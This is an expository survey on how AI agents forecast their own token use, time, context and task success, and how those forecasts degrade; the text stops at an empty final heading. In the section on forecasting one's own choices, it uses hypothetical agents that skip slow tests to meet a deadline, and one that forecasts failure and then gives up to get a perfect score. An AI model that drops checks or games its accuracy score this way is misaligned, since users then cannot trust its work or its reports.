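# How AI agents' forecasts of their own future states degrade over long tasks

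## What an agent forecasts about itself, and how forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and reading the results. An agent that works alone for hours repeatedly needs to estimate how much time and money it has left, how much of its earlier work it will still have in view, what its next command will do, and whether it will finish. Each of these estimates is a self-forecast. People rely on self-forecasts when they decide whether to start a task and when to step in, and an agent acts on one whenever it continues a job that it could have stopped early.

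In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to move a program from an old date-handling library to a new one, with a limit of ninety minutes and five million tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of a word, and providers use it to count and bill the text a model reads and writes.

### The agent loop and the growing context

The agent searches the program for calls to the old library, reads the list, opens a file, rewrites a few lines, runs the tests, reads the failures and decides what to do next. Each round of observing, deciding and acting is a step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs such rounds. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool,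 the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares the model to an engine and uses "agent" for the system that repeatedly calls it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, a study of how agents handle time, also use "agent" for the model inside its harness. The distinction between model and agent matters for self-forecasts because the harness controls what information the model receives.

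The model's context is all the text it can see at a given step. The harness resends the history every time, so the context grows and the model reads more tokens at each step than at the one before. Suppose the company's instructions fill 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. The model then reads 10,000 tokens at step 1 and 128,000 at step 60. Over *n* steps it reads 10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) tokens, which comes to 4.14 million for sixty steps. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a method for forecasting token use, gives an exact rule for this effect: if one stretch of work lengthens the context by *g* tokens and *m* calls follow, it adds *m* × *g* tokens to the total. A 6,000-token error log that arrives at step 10 therefore adds 300,000 tokens by step 60.

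Anyone comparing two token forecasts has to check which tokens they count. Ouyang and colleagues count everything the provider bills, re-reading included. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, a test of whether agents can estimate their own budgets, count only fresh tokens at each turn. A feature of Anthropic's Claude models described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* also counts each piece of text once, however often the client resends it. Sixty steps of the library job come to 4.14 million tokens with re-reading and 130,000 without. (Providers soften the gap by caching, that is, by reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. As Bolin explains, this makes the work of running the model grow linearly, although the data sent still grows with the square of the number of steps.)

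The context also has a maximum size, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives this as a million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for most older ones. It also says that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, a decline known as "context rot". When the history nears a set limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older context with a summary. This frees space but loses detail.

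### Four targets that move together

The agent has to forecast its resources, its context, its environment and its success.

Resources are the tokens, money and time that the rest of the job will take. Lin and colleagues separate an internal budget, the computation used by the model's own reasoning, from an external one, the outside resources its actions commit, such as money or warehouse stock. An agent needs a current reading of its resources to forecast them, and it may not have one. Anthropic lists only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that automatically receive a running count of the space left in their context. Developers can give some other models a token countdown through task budgets, though Anthropic describes that figure as a hint and does not enforce it. Time is harder to track because, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out, a language model has no internal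 clock. It has to infer the time from its context or call a tool that reads a clock. An agent can therefore misjudge its remaining time because it misjudges the work ahead or because it doesn't know the current time.

In a forecast about context, the agent predicts what it will still be able to see later. If it expects the next summary to drop the list of unconverted files, it should save the list to disk now.

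The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as files, tests, servers and other people. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop formally and divides its state into two parts. The agent has full access to the log of its own interactions, but it sees only part of the state of the system it works on, through what its tools return. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that many environments change while the agent does nothing, because others act in them too. In the library job, a colleague might edit one of the same files at minute forty.

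Success, finally, is a forecast about the whole run: will the program work on the new library, inside the budget, by the deadline?

The errors in these forecasts are linked. Suppose the agent planned for sixty steps at eighty seconds each, or eighty minutes in total, and discovers at step 20 that the new library treats time zones differently. Repairs add ten steps, so the job takes 93 minutes and misses the deadline. Token use rises from 4.14 million to 5.53 million, a third more for a sixth more steps, and exceeds the budget. If the harness compacts the context at 140,000 tokens, the agent reaches that threshold near the end. The summary reduces token use somewhat, but it may drop the note on which files still follow the old time-zone rule, which then causes another surprise. One wrong guess about a library has made all four forecasts wrong. A poor token forecast is therefore weak evidence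 that an agent is bad at counting tokens, since the agent may have misjudged how the environment would behave.

### Lead time and progress

Suppose an agent predicts at step 5 that the tests will pass at step 60, then at step 55 makes a new prediction about step 60. Lead time is the number of steps between making a forecast and the step it is about, which is 55 for the first prediction and 5 for the second. Progress is how far into the task the agent is when it makes the forecast, here step 5 and step 55. When the target step is fixed, each step forward increases progress and shortens lead time, so the two are easy to confuse.

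A prediction made at step 5 about step 10 and one made at step 55 about step 60 both look five steps ahead, but the agent makes the first with 18,000 tokens of context and the second with 118,000. If its five-step forecasts are worse at step 55 than at step 5, the cause cannot be how far ahead it is predicting.

Economists distinguish "fixed-event" from "fixed-horizon" forecasts. *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts (2018)*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of monthly forecasts of inflation in 2017, which are fixed-event, and monthly forecasts of inflation over the coming twelve months, which are fixed-horizon. Fixed-event forecasts ought to get better as the event approaches. A forecaster who knows everything she knew last month, and something more, can always repeat last month's forecast,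 so a good one should never do worse on average. Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, estimate from German data that in mid-September a sensible 80% range for this year's growth is about 0.35 percentage points either side of the forecast, against 2 points for next year's.

"Degrades over long tasks" can therefore mean that error rises with lead time, or that forecasts of a fixed outcome fail to improve as the agent progresses. The first is normal in any uncertain world, so we mainly want to know how fast the error rises. The second means the agent did worse than it could have, assuming, as the economists' argument does, that it forgets nothing. But an agent whose harness has compacted its context may know less at step 55 than it did at step 30. A flat or worsening curve might then reflect lost information or a poor reading of the information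 that remains, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

Most studies of agents vary progress, meaning how far into the task the agent is when it makes a forecast. Lin and colleagues ask for an estimate at every turn. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ask for one after every tool call, and Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ask a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Most studies of environment models (also called "world models"), which predict what the surroundings will do after an action, vary lead time, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks. Ni and colleagues' model takes the log so far, the agent's proposed actions and a lead time, or horizon, as inputs and returns the observation expected at that horizon. Applying findings from one group of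 studies to the other requires a separate argument.

Error measured in tokens can be misleading for budget forecasts because it tends to shrink as fewer tokens remain to be spent, even if the agent learns nothing. An agent that always predicts half of what it will need is off by two million tokens when four million remain and by 50,000 when 100,000 remain, but its relative error is 50% both times.

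### Scoring forecasts of success

Suppose the company gives out five such jobs and two succeed. Forecaster A assigns a high probability of success to every job, while Forecaster B assigns 40% to each. The middle column shows A's figures minus 45 percentage points.

| Job | Outcome | A | A, lowered | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | failure | 90% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | success | 85% | 40% | 40% |
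| 4 | failure | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | failure | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Average forecast | 40% succeed | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | | 45 points | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Under the strict definition that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) give in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the event happens in a share *p* of the cases to which a forecaster gives probability *p*. B meets that standard. Barkan and colleagues define overconfidence as the average predicted success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. A's overconfidence is 85 − 40 = 45 points. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) rank agreement between these averages as the weakest of four levels of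 calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

AUROC is the chance that an agent gave a randomly chosen success higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. A ranks the success higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. B ties every pair and scores 0.5. Subtracting 45 points from all of A's forecasts removes the overconfidence but doesn't change the AUROC. Dimitriadis and colleagues state that any transformation that preserves the order of the forecasts leaves the ROC curve, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues use this fact to check whether a sceptical prompt makes an agent better at telling successes from failures or only lowers its confidence.

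So A ranks jobs well but is badly calibrated, and which matters more depends on the decision. A manager with time to review two jobs out of five can use the ranking, but one deciding whether a job is worth its cost needs the probability itself, and A would mislead her every time. Poor calibration can do a lot of harm even when two forecasters rank almost equally well. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart-disease risk with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the slightly better ranking overestimated risk, and at the usual 20% threshold it would have marked 206 men in 1,000 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

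The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues split it into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty from the base rate. For A, this gives 0.31 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.41. Nearly everything wrong with A's forecasts is miscalibration, which a simple correction can largely repair. No correction helps B, because its forecasts contain no information about which job will fail.

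Five jobs are enough to show how the scores are calculated, but too few to support conclusions about an agent's forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Kaddour and colleagues had 100 tasks, which was enough to show a large gap between the averages but left little data for finer analysis.

### Scoring forecasts of cost

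For tokens, money and time, a range is more useful than a single figure. The basic measure of such forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted interval. If the agent gives a 90% range for each of the five jobs and the true amount falls inside three of them, coverage is 60% and the ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place. An agent can get full coverage just by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a billion tokens. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply coverage by a tightness term, which is 1 minus the ratio of the interval's width to the true remaining amount. If two million tokens remain, a forecast of 1.5 to 2.5 million scores 0.5, and one of 1.9 to 2.1 million scores 0.9. A forecast of 1.0 to 1.9 million scores 0 because it misses. This kind of score can favor a narrow range that often misses over a wide one that rarely does, so the hit rate of an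 agent trained on it is not comparable with the coverage of ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time.

### Where the forecast comes from

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent, and studies do this differently. Barkan and colleagues ask the agent mid-task. Kaddour and colleagues ask a separate agent built on the same model, giving it either the task or the record of the run so far. Lin and colleagues record a whole run with no budget limit, then replay the record up to each turn and ask there, because asking during the run would use tokens. Replay keeps the questions from affecting the run, but the agent can't act on its answers.

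A statistical model trained on past runs can make forecasts without asking the agent for an estimate. Ouyang and colleagues fit ensembles of small decision trees to completed runs, using only facts available at the time of the forecast, and update the prediction after each call. Separate models predict the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the method then widens that range according to how far such ranges missed on tasks set aside for this adjustment. This approach depends on having past runs that resemble the current one.

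In step-by-step simulation, an agent uses an environment model to predict the result of its next action, treats that prediction as if it had happened, and predicts again from there. A run of several steps, real or simulated, is called a rollout. Simulation is the only one of these methods that describes what will happen along the way, so an agent can use it to compare plans that nobody has tried. It is also the only one that bases later predictions on its own earlier mistakes.

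When two sources forecast the same run, a disagreement between them helps locate a fault. One of the methods Ouyang and colleagues compare uses the agent's own cost estimates. If the trees predict the remaining cost well from a history and the agent's estimate from the same history fails, the history contained the information and the agent did not use it. If both fail, the cost may have been unpredictable at that point.

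## Theory: when small prediction errors grow and when they do not

When an agent simulates its task step by step, only the first prediction starts from a real observation. Each later one starts from the previous prediction, which is already slightly wrong, so a forecast fifty steps ahead combines its own error with the effects of forty-nine earlier ones. Those effects fade if the environment shrinks small differences between states and grow if it amplifies them.

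### The error-growth bound

Let *e* be the largest error the model makes in a single step. Let *L* be the environment's sensitivity: if two states differ by some amount and the agent takes the same action in both, the next states differ by at most *L* times that amount. At *L* = 1.1 a difference can grow by 10% a step, and at *L* = 0.9 it shrinks by at least 10%. (Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant.)

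Suppose the forecast is already off by *d*. Even a perfect model would now be off by up to *L* × *d* at the next step, because it would start from the wrong state. The real model adds a new mistake of at most *e*, so the next error is at most *L* × *d* + *e*. Starting from a correct state, this gives *e* after one step, *e*(1 + *L*) after two and *e*(1 + *L* + *L*²) after three. After *H* steps the error is at most

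*e*(1 + *L* + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹) = *e*(*L*ᴴ − 1)/(*L* − 1),

or simply *eH* when *L* = 1. For a one-step error of 0.01 the bound comes to:

| Sensitivity *L* | 10 steps | 50 steps | Limit as steps increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | none |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.10 |

All three rows describe models with the same one-step error, yet at fifty steps the top and bottom bounds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. When *L* is 1.1, halving the one-step error halves the bound at every lead time, but the bound grows back to its previous level in only about seven more steps.

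The timing of a mistake matters too. At *L* = 1.1, a mistake in the first of fifty steps can grow 107-fold by the end, and the first ten steps account for 62% of the bound. At *L* = 0.9, the first mistake has almost vanished by the end, and the most recent mistakes account for most of the bound. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, point out that the usual way of training environment models gives every one-step error the same weight, regardless of when it occurs.

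Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the bound for environments that involve chance, generalizing an earlier result for deterministic ones. They also gave an example where the bound is exact, in which the environment multiplies the state by *L* at every step and the model does the same but always adds *e*, so all the mistakes are in the same direction. When mistakes are in different directions, they partly cancel, and the actual error is smaller than the bound.

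Their theorem holds with *L* as the sensitivity of either the environment or the model, whichever is smaller. Building a model that shrinks every difference between states would lower *L* but raise the one-step error *e*. For example, if the environment multiplies a state by 1.1 and the model multiplies it by 0.9, the one-step error is a fifth of the state's size, which is far above 0.01 unless the state is tiny. When Asadi and colleagues trained agents inside learned models of two standard control problems, an intermediate cap on the model's sensitivity gave the best results.

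### What the bound assumes

The proof by Asadi and colleagues requires the one-step error to stay below *e* in every state. A later version in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) requires this only in the states that the rollouts visit. Developers usually measure one-step error on real histories, but rollouts drift into states that the model never saw in training, where its errors are probably larger. An *e* measured on real histories can therefore be too small to meet even this weaker condition.

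The bound also needs a sensible measure of distance between states. This is easy to define for a robot arm, whose state is a list of angles and speeds, but much harder for a program. One wrong character in a file path can make a working command fail at the next step, while a hundred changed comments have no effect. Some models predict in an internal numerical representation, where distance is easier to compute, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three patterns of growth there. But a small distance between two internal representations need not mean a small difference to the task. For a coding agent, the three rows of the table are therefore better read as three kinds of situation than as figures to use in a calculation.

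A further assumption is that the forecaster uses each prediction as input to the next. Li and colleagues train a model that predicts the final state directly from the present state and the whole sequence of planned actions, so there are no intermediate predictions whose errors could grow. However, the combined effect of fifty actions is harder to learn than the effect of one, so the model's error may still rise with lead time.

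If no two states can be more than 1 apart, an upper bound on error above 1, such as 11.6, is uninformative. It doesn't show that errors actually explode. Measured rollouts broadly follow the theory in simple systems. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) found that errors levelled off in stable systems and grew quickly near instability.

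### Forecasts of totals

Errors in forecasts of total tokens, money and time grow differently, because each total is a sum. If the agent underestimates how much its third call will use, this alone doesn't make its estimate for the fourth any worse. How fast the error in the total grows depends on whether the errors for individual calls are independent or share a cause.

Suppose a job has forty calls that should use 1,000 tokens each, counted once, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 300 tokens per call. If the errors are independent, overruns and underruns partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is 300 × √40, or about 1,900 tokens, which is about 5% of the expected 40,000. If the errors are fully correlated, every call's forecast is off by the same amount in the same direction, and the typical error in the total is 300 × 40 = 12,000 tokens, or 30%.

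JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, gives an example of the same mistake. A technician calibrates ten resistors against a single reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and wires them in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for their total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the reference affects all ten equally.

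Most real jobs fall between these extremes. The general formula in JCGM gives a combined error of *s*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)) for *n* equal errors of size *s* with correlation *r* between each pair. A correlation of 0.1 raises the typical error for the forty calls from 1,900 tokens to 4,200. An agent that estimates each call carefully but assumes the errors are independent will give a range less than half as wide as it should be.

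The relative error of a total can therefore shrink as a task gets longer. If the errors are independent, it is 30% for one call, 9.5% for ten, 4.7% for forty and 2.4% for 160, though the error in tokens keeps rising. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, it also falls, but never below about 9.5%. If they are fully correlated, it stays at 30%. So an agent could predict its token use with a smaller percentage error on a long task than on a short one, even while its forecasts of the surroundings get worse with every step ahead.

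Re-reading increases the relative error only slightly. If the provider bills each call's 1,000 tokens again at every later call, the forty calls come to 820,000 tokens. Independent errors of 300 tokens per call then produce a typical error of about 45,000 tokens in the total, or 5.4%, compared with 4.7% without re-reading. An error in the number of steps has a larger effect. In the library job described earlier, a sixth more steps raised token use by a third. The number of steps depends on what the agent finds in the environment, so errors in forecasting the environment also cause errors in forecasting total token use.

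One advantage of shared errors is that past runs can reveal them. If an agent's estimates have consistently been 30% too low on past jobs, the user can scale them up. JCGM recommends correcting a known bias this way rather than widening the range to cover it. Scaling does not reduce errors that are independent from call to call.

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) conclude that tool-using language models do not fail exponentially. They score how far each response departs from the correct facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that the sum of these scores grows at most linearly and that its departures from its expected value grow as the square root of the number of calls. But the linear bound holds whatever the agent does, because each call adds at most 1 to the sum. The square-root result also assumes that each response's influence on later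 ones fades geometrically, which is much like assuming *L* is below 1.

Their experiments are more informative than the theorem here. Three small models made chains of 10 to 60 calls to tools with fixed, stored answers, and the average score per call stayed between 0.50 and 0.55. If earlier mistakes had been causing later ones, that score should have risen along the chain. This is decent evidence that errors don't compound when small models look up facts, where a bad answer to one question has little effect on the next. It is weaker evidence about a coding agent whose step 40 runs on the files it changed at step 10.

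### What a fresh observation resets

An agent that looks at its surroundings can replace its prediction of the present with what it sees. At *L* = 1.1 and *e* = 0.01, the error in a forecast made at step 0 for step 50 is at most 11.6. If the agent looks again at step 40 and observes accurately, the bound falls to 0.16, because errors have only ten steps to grow. Any error in the observation also grows, by a factor of up to 2.6 over those ten steps.

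In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues work out how often an agent must observe a simple class of systems to keep its average error bounded. A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking something by combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements. In their setup, each measurement arrives only with some fixed probability, as over a bad radio link. Each missed measurement lets the squared error grow by a factor of *L*². If the chance of a miss times *L*² is 1 or more, long gaps are common enough to make the average squared error grow without limit. For a system with a single variable, the chance of a measurement at each step must therefore exceed 1 − 1/*L*², which is 36% at *L* = 1.25 and about 17% at *L* = 1.1. In their simulation at *L* = 1.25, the error grew sharply when 30% of measurements arrived, which is below the threshold,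 but not when 40% did.

The threshold exists because the gaps between observations are random and some are very long. If an agent looks every twenty steps without fail, no gap is longer than twenty steps, so its error stays finite at any *L* in a system this simple. That error may still be far too large for the forecast to be useful, and how far ahead the agent should plan is a separate question.

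Fan and colleagues recommend checking against an authoritative source about every nine steps. Nine is the number of steps it takes for a response's influence to fall below 5% if 70% of it survives each step. This measures how quickly errors fade by themselves, assuming they do, so it's an odd basis for scheduling checks. If errors grow, nine steps may be much too long. Their mathematics also treats each check as a complete reset, which an agent can't count on in at least three situations.

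The first is a wrong belief that the agent never checks, however often it observes other things. Suppose the coding agent from the library job wrongly noted at step 12 that it had converted a file. It can read test results at every later step and still hold the belief at step 60 if no test touches that file. Compaction can make this worse by keeping the note while dropping the evidence behind it.

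A variable the agent can't observe causes similar trouble, even if the agent checks everything it can. The result from Sinopoli and colleagues requires the measurements to reveal, directly or indirectly, every part of the state in which errors would otherwise keep growing. If a server will refuse requests after a quota that no tool reports, the agent can't use its observations to correct its forecast before the requests fail.

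After an irreversible action, an agent can still correct its forecast by observing the result, but it can't undo the action. If it deletes the only copy of a configuration file, listing the directory immediately corrects its belief about what is on the disk but doesn't restore the file. The agent may then correctly estimate that its chance of success is low.

### Forecasting one's own choices

An agent's future depends heavily on its own later choices, which it usually hasn't made yet. The weather also amplifies small differences, and weather forecasts also get worse with lead time, but tomorrow's rain doesn't depend on what the forecaster does next. Asadi and colleagues leave out the agent's later choices by fixing the sequence of actions in advance. A real agent picks its action at step 30 after reading the result of step 29, so to predict step 50 it has to predict its own reactions to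 results it hasn't seen.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. In the standard theory, an agent has beliefs about an environment and treats its own behavior as separate from it. The agents in this paper have beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves, so they can be uncertain about themselves. With enough experience, their predictions become correct if the true universe is among those they consider possible. This result applies to idealized reasoners and gives no error rate for an agent partway through a task.

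The agent's reactions can also make forecasting easier. Suppose the environment would multiply a deviation from the plan by 1.1 at each step, but the agent's corrections subtract 0.3 times the current deviation. The combined factor is 0.8, and one-step errors of 0.01 never accumulate beyond 0.05. A competent agent that keeps fixing failing tests may well get them to pass by one of many routes, so it can forecast the end of the job better than the middle. An agent that reacts badly makes forecasting harder. If its attempted repairs add 0.1 times the current deviation, the factor rises to 1.2. In both cases, *e* now includes errors in predicting the agent's own actions.

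When an agent acts on its forecast, it can change the outcome it was predicting. Researchers call such a prediction "performative". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts, unlike forecasts of natural events, change the economy and so invalidate themselves.

In an extreme case, no correct forecast exists. Suppose a coding agent skips its slowest tests whenever it puts its chance of meeting the deadline below 50%, and that it meets the deadline if and only if it skips them. Any forecast below 50% then leads to certain success, and any other forecast leads to certain failure, so every forecast is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for Covid-19,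 where a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing that prevents them.

The sudden switch at 50% causes the problem. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, economists showed in 1954 that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. If the agent cuts tests gradually as its forecast rises, so that its chance of success is 90% minus half its forecast, then a forecast of 60% is correct. Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting each option separately, for example, "if I run all the tests I will miss the deadline; if I skip the slow ones I will meet it." Both forecasts can be right, provided that forecasting affects the outcome only through the choice of option and that no hidden factor influences both the choice and the outcome. These conditional forecasts are also more useful than a single probability to an agent deciding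 what to do next.

Accuracy alone is a poor goal when a forecast can affect the outcome. An agent that predicts failure with certainty and then gives up earns the best possible Brier score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves predictions of the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world to suit the predictions. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always achievable even when predictions influence outcomes, under a definition of accuracy based on statistical tests, but finds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. Scoring forecasts on replays of finished runs avoids this problem because the forecasts cannot change the outcomes, but a good score on replays may not carry over to an agent that uses its forecasts to decide whether to continue.

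## Simulation experiments: predicting the environment several steps ahead

Researchers measure how forecasts worsen with lead time by giving an environment model a starting state and a list of actions, having it predict several steps without further observations of the real system, and comparing its last prediction with what happened. Robotics researchers ran such tests before anyone ran them on language models.

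### Learned models of physical systems

Lambert and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a system's next state and then chained the predictions together. Their simplest systems had three numbers updated by a linear rule, which let them set the stability directly and change one thing at a time. They also simulated a cart balancing a pole, a robot arm and a four-rotor drone, and used recordings from a real 27-gram drone and a real four-legged robot.

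The system's stability affected the error more than anything else the researchers varied, and in unstable systems the error grew too fast to plot. Extra noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 numbers to 81 didn't make it grow faster either, as long as the researchers kept the larger system from amplifying differences more than the smaller one. On the linear systems, network size and the amount of training data hardly mattered, and a plain linear model did about as well as a neural network.

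The second-largest cause of error was the influence of the actions, which the networks had no way to learn. The actions were random, and their effect on the system changed from trial to trial. Setting them to zero cut the error about a hundredfold.

In stable systems the error levelled off, as expected from the growth bound, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control. The study also found that, although error grew with lead time, it fell during the run in the simulated robot tasks when the same kind of model predicted a single step from the true state. This happened because the controllers were steadying the robots.

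### Diplomacy and a betting market

Ni and colleagues tested language models in two environments where other people's choices affect what happens next. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect together under the rules, so anyone who knows every order can work out the next board position exactly. On Polymarket, people bet on future events, and the models had to predict how a price would move.

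Each test had two versions. In one, the model saw every player's orders, so in Diplomacy it only had to apply the rules. In the other, it saw only the orders of one player, the agent, and had to anticipate the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers trained on 20,000 examples, predicted the whole next Diplomacy board correctly 65% of the time when it saw all orders and 21% when the other players' orders were hidden. GPT-6-Sol, an OpenAI model that they prompted without further training and ran at low reasoning effort, was correct 41% and 7.5% of the time, respectively.

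To test longer forecasts, the researchers took 500 five-step stretches, each from a different game. In one version, the model started each step from its own previous prediction, and in the other it started from the true board. Both versions end with a forecast of the same fifth board, so the point in the game is the same and only the lead time differs, with five steps in the first version and one in the second. The unit score in the table gives partial credit for each army or fleet predicted in the right place.

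| Model | Other players' orders | Exact boards, 1 step ahead | Exact boards, 5 steps ahead | Unit score, 1 step ahead | Unit score, 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | given | 68.8% | 13.2% | 97.9% | 94.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | given | 57.2% | 0.2% | 96.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | hidden | 22.4% | 0.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | hidden | 10.4% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 53.9% |

The zeros are weak evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. A model that gets 22% of boards right one at a time would get five in a row right about once in 1,800 tries even if its errors were independent, so the expected number of successes in 500 stretches is less than one.

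The unit scores are more informative. Suppose each step introduces errors in a fixed share of the correct units, and those errors neither cause others nor get corrected. With all orders given, GPT-6-Sol's score of 96.4% would fall to 83.3% after five steps, and the measured figure is 83.4%. With orders hidden, its 86.6% would fall to 48.7%, compared with a measured 53.9%. This calculation is rough because it applies the error rate at the fifth step to all five, but it suggests that errors accumulated about as fast as independent mistakes would, or a little slower, with no sign of amplification. Five steps is a short test, though. If errors grew by 10% a step, the total would be only about a fifth larger than with no growth after five steps, but more than twenty times larger after fifty.

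Hiding the other players' orders lowered accuracy even one step ahead, and more training data helped little. When Ni and colleagues increased a smaller model's training data from 5,000 examples to 320,000, its one-step accuracy rose from 49% to 88% with all orders given, but only from 16% to 25% with the other players' orders hidden. With those orders hidden, accuracy was still below 2% in the movement phases, where the players' orders interact most.

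Even perfect knowledge of the rules doesn't help much here. The researchers took predicted orders from DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, and passed them to the game's rules engine. DipNet predicted 46% of the other players' orders correctly, more than any of the language models did, yet the resulting board was exactly right in only 0.1% of movement phases. A coding agent has a milder version of this problem when others are editing the same files.

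The Polymarket results are less clear. Over 24 hours, Qwen3-8B predicted the price's direction correctly 61% of the time when it chained hourly forecasts and 64% when it forecast the whole day at once, with all traders' orders given. The chain did worse even though it received the real trading activity every hour. But the gap is small for 500 cases, and GPT-6-Sol did slightly better with the chain. No model had a smaller average price error than a forecast of no change.

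The prompted models overestimated the probability that the price would stay the same, and the overestimate grew as the horizon lengthened from five minutes to an hour to a day. A small Qwen model trained on all three horizons gave probabilities that matched how often the price stayed the same at each one. So a model can learn how quickly its environment becomes uncertain, even if it can't predict which way it will change.

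### Why text scores fall more slowly

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much gentler declines in simpler environments. The researchers had a language model write a Python program to model each of seven text environments, including a maze, a simulated household, a shopping site and the word game Wordle. Each program predicts the text the agent will see after its next action. The researchers ran the programs for up to five steps on recorded actions, feeding each prediction back in, and scored the overlap between predicted and actual words from 0 to 1.

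The score of the program's most accurate version, which also looks up exact phrases from its training data, fell from 0.69 at one step to 0.58 at five. A version without the lookup table fell further, from 0.56 to 0.40. A language model prompted to predict the text directly fell from 0.64 to 0.59. None of these declines was as steep as the collapse in exact predictions of Diplomacy boards.

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Suppose the true text is "The drawer 3 is open. In it, you see a key", and the model predicts the same sentences with "cup" in place of "key". Ten of the eleven words match, giving a word-overlap score of 0.91, but an agent looking for the key would go to the wrong place. Word overlap and exact accuracy also differ widely in Bai and colleagues' own Wordle results, where the version with the lookup table had a word overlap of 0.72 but got the full row of letter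 feedback right only 27% of the time.

The Diplomacy study also shows this contrast. With all orders given, the share of boards Qwen3-8B predicted exactly fell from 69% to 13%, while its unit score, which gives partial credit, fell by less than four points. Measured by partial credit, accuracy in Diplomacy with known orders declines no faster than in the text environments.

The seven text environments also have only one actor, so they correspond to the Diplomacy tests in which the model sees every player's orders. When the model couldn't see the other players' orders, even the partial-credit score fell by about 31 points over the extra four steps.

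The richness of the environment probably matters as well. Across the seven text environments, an average of a third of the test situations also appeared exactly in the training data, and in the maze 87% did. Many observations follow fixed templates, so a program can get most of the sentence right even when it no longer represents the situation correctly. But nobody has varied richness while holding the scoring and the number of actors constant, so it is unknown how much of the difference richness explains.

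Bai and colleagues tested whether forecasts are good enough to act on, which neither type of score measures directly, by letting an agent compare the predicted results of several possible next actions before choosing one. A specially trained language model had the best one-step word overlap, 0.85, yet agents using it completed 63.5% of tasks, compared with 74.4% for agents with no environment model. The program without the lookup table had an overlap of 0.57, and agents using it completed 76.4%. This is well above the language model's result, but its difference from the result with no model is within the normal variation between runs. To choose well, an agent needs predictions that correctly show how the results of its options differ, and those differences may be only a few words.

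### Whole procedures on a computer

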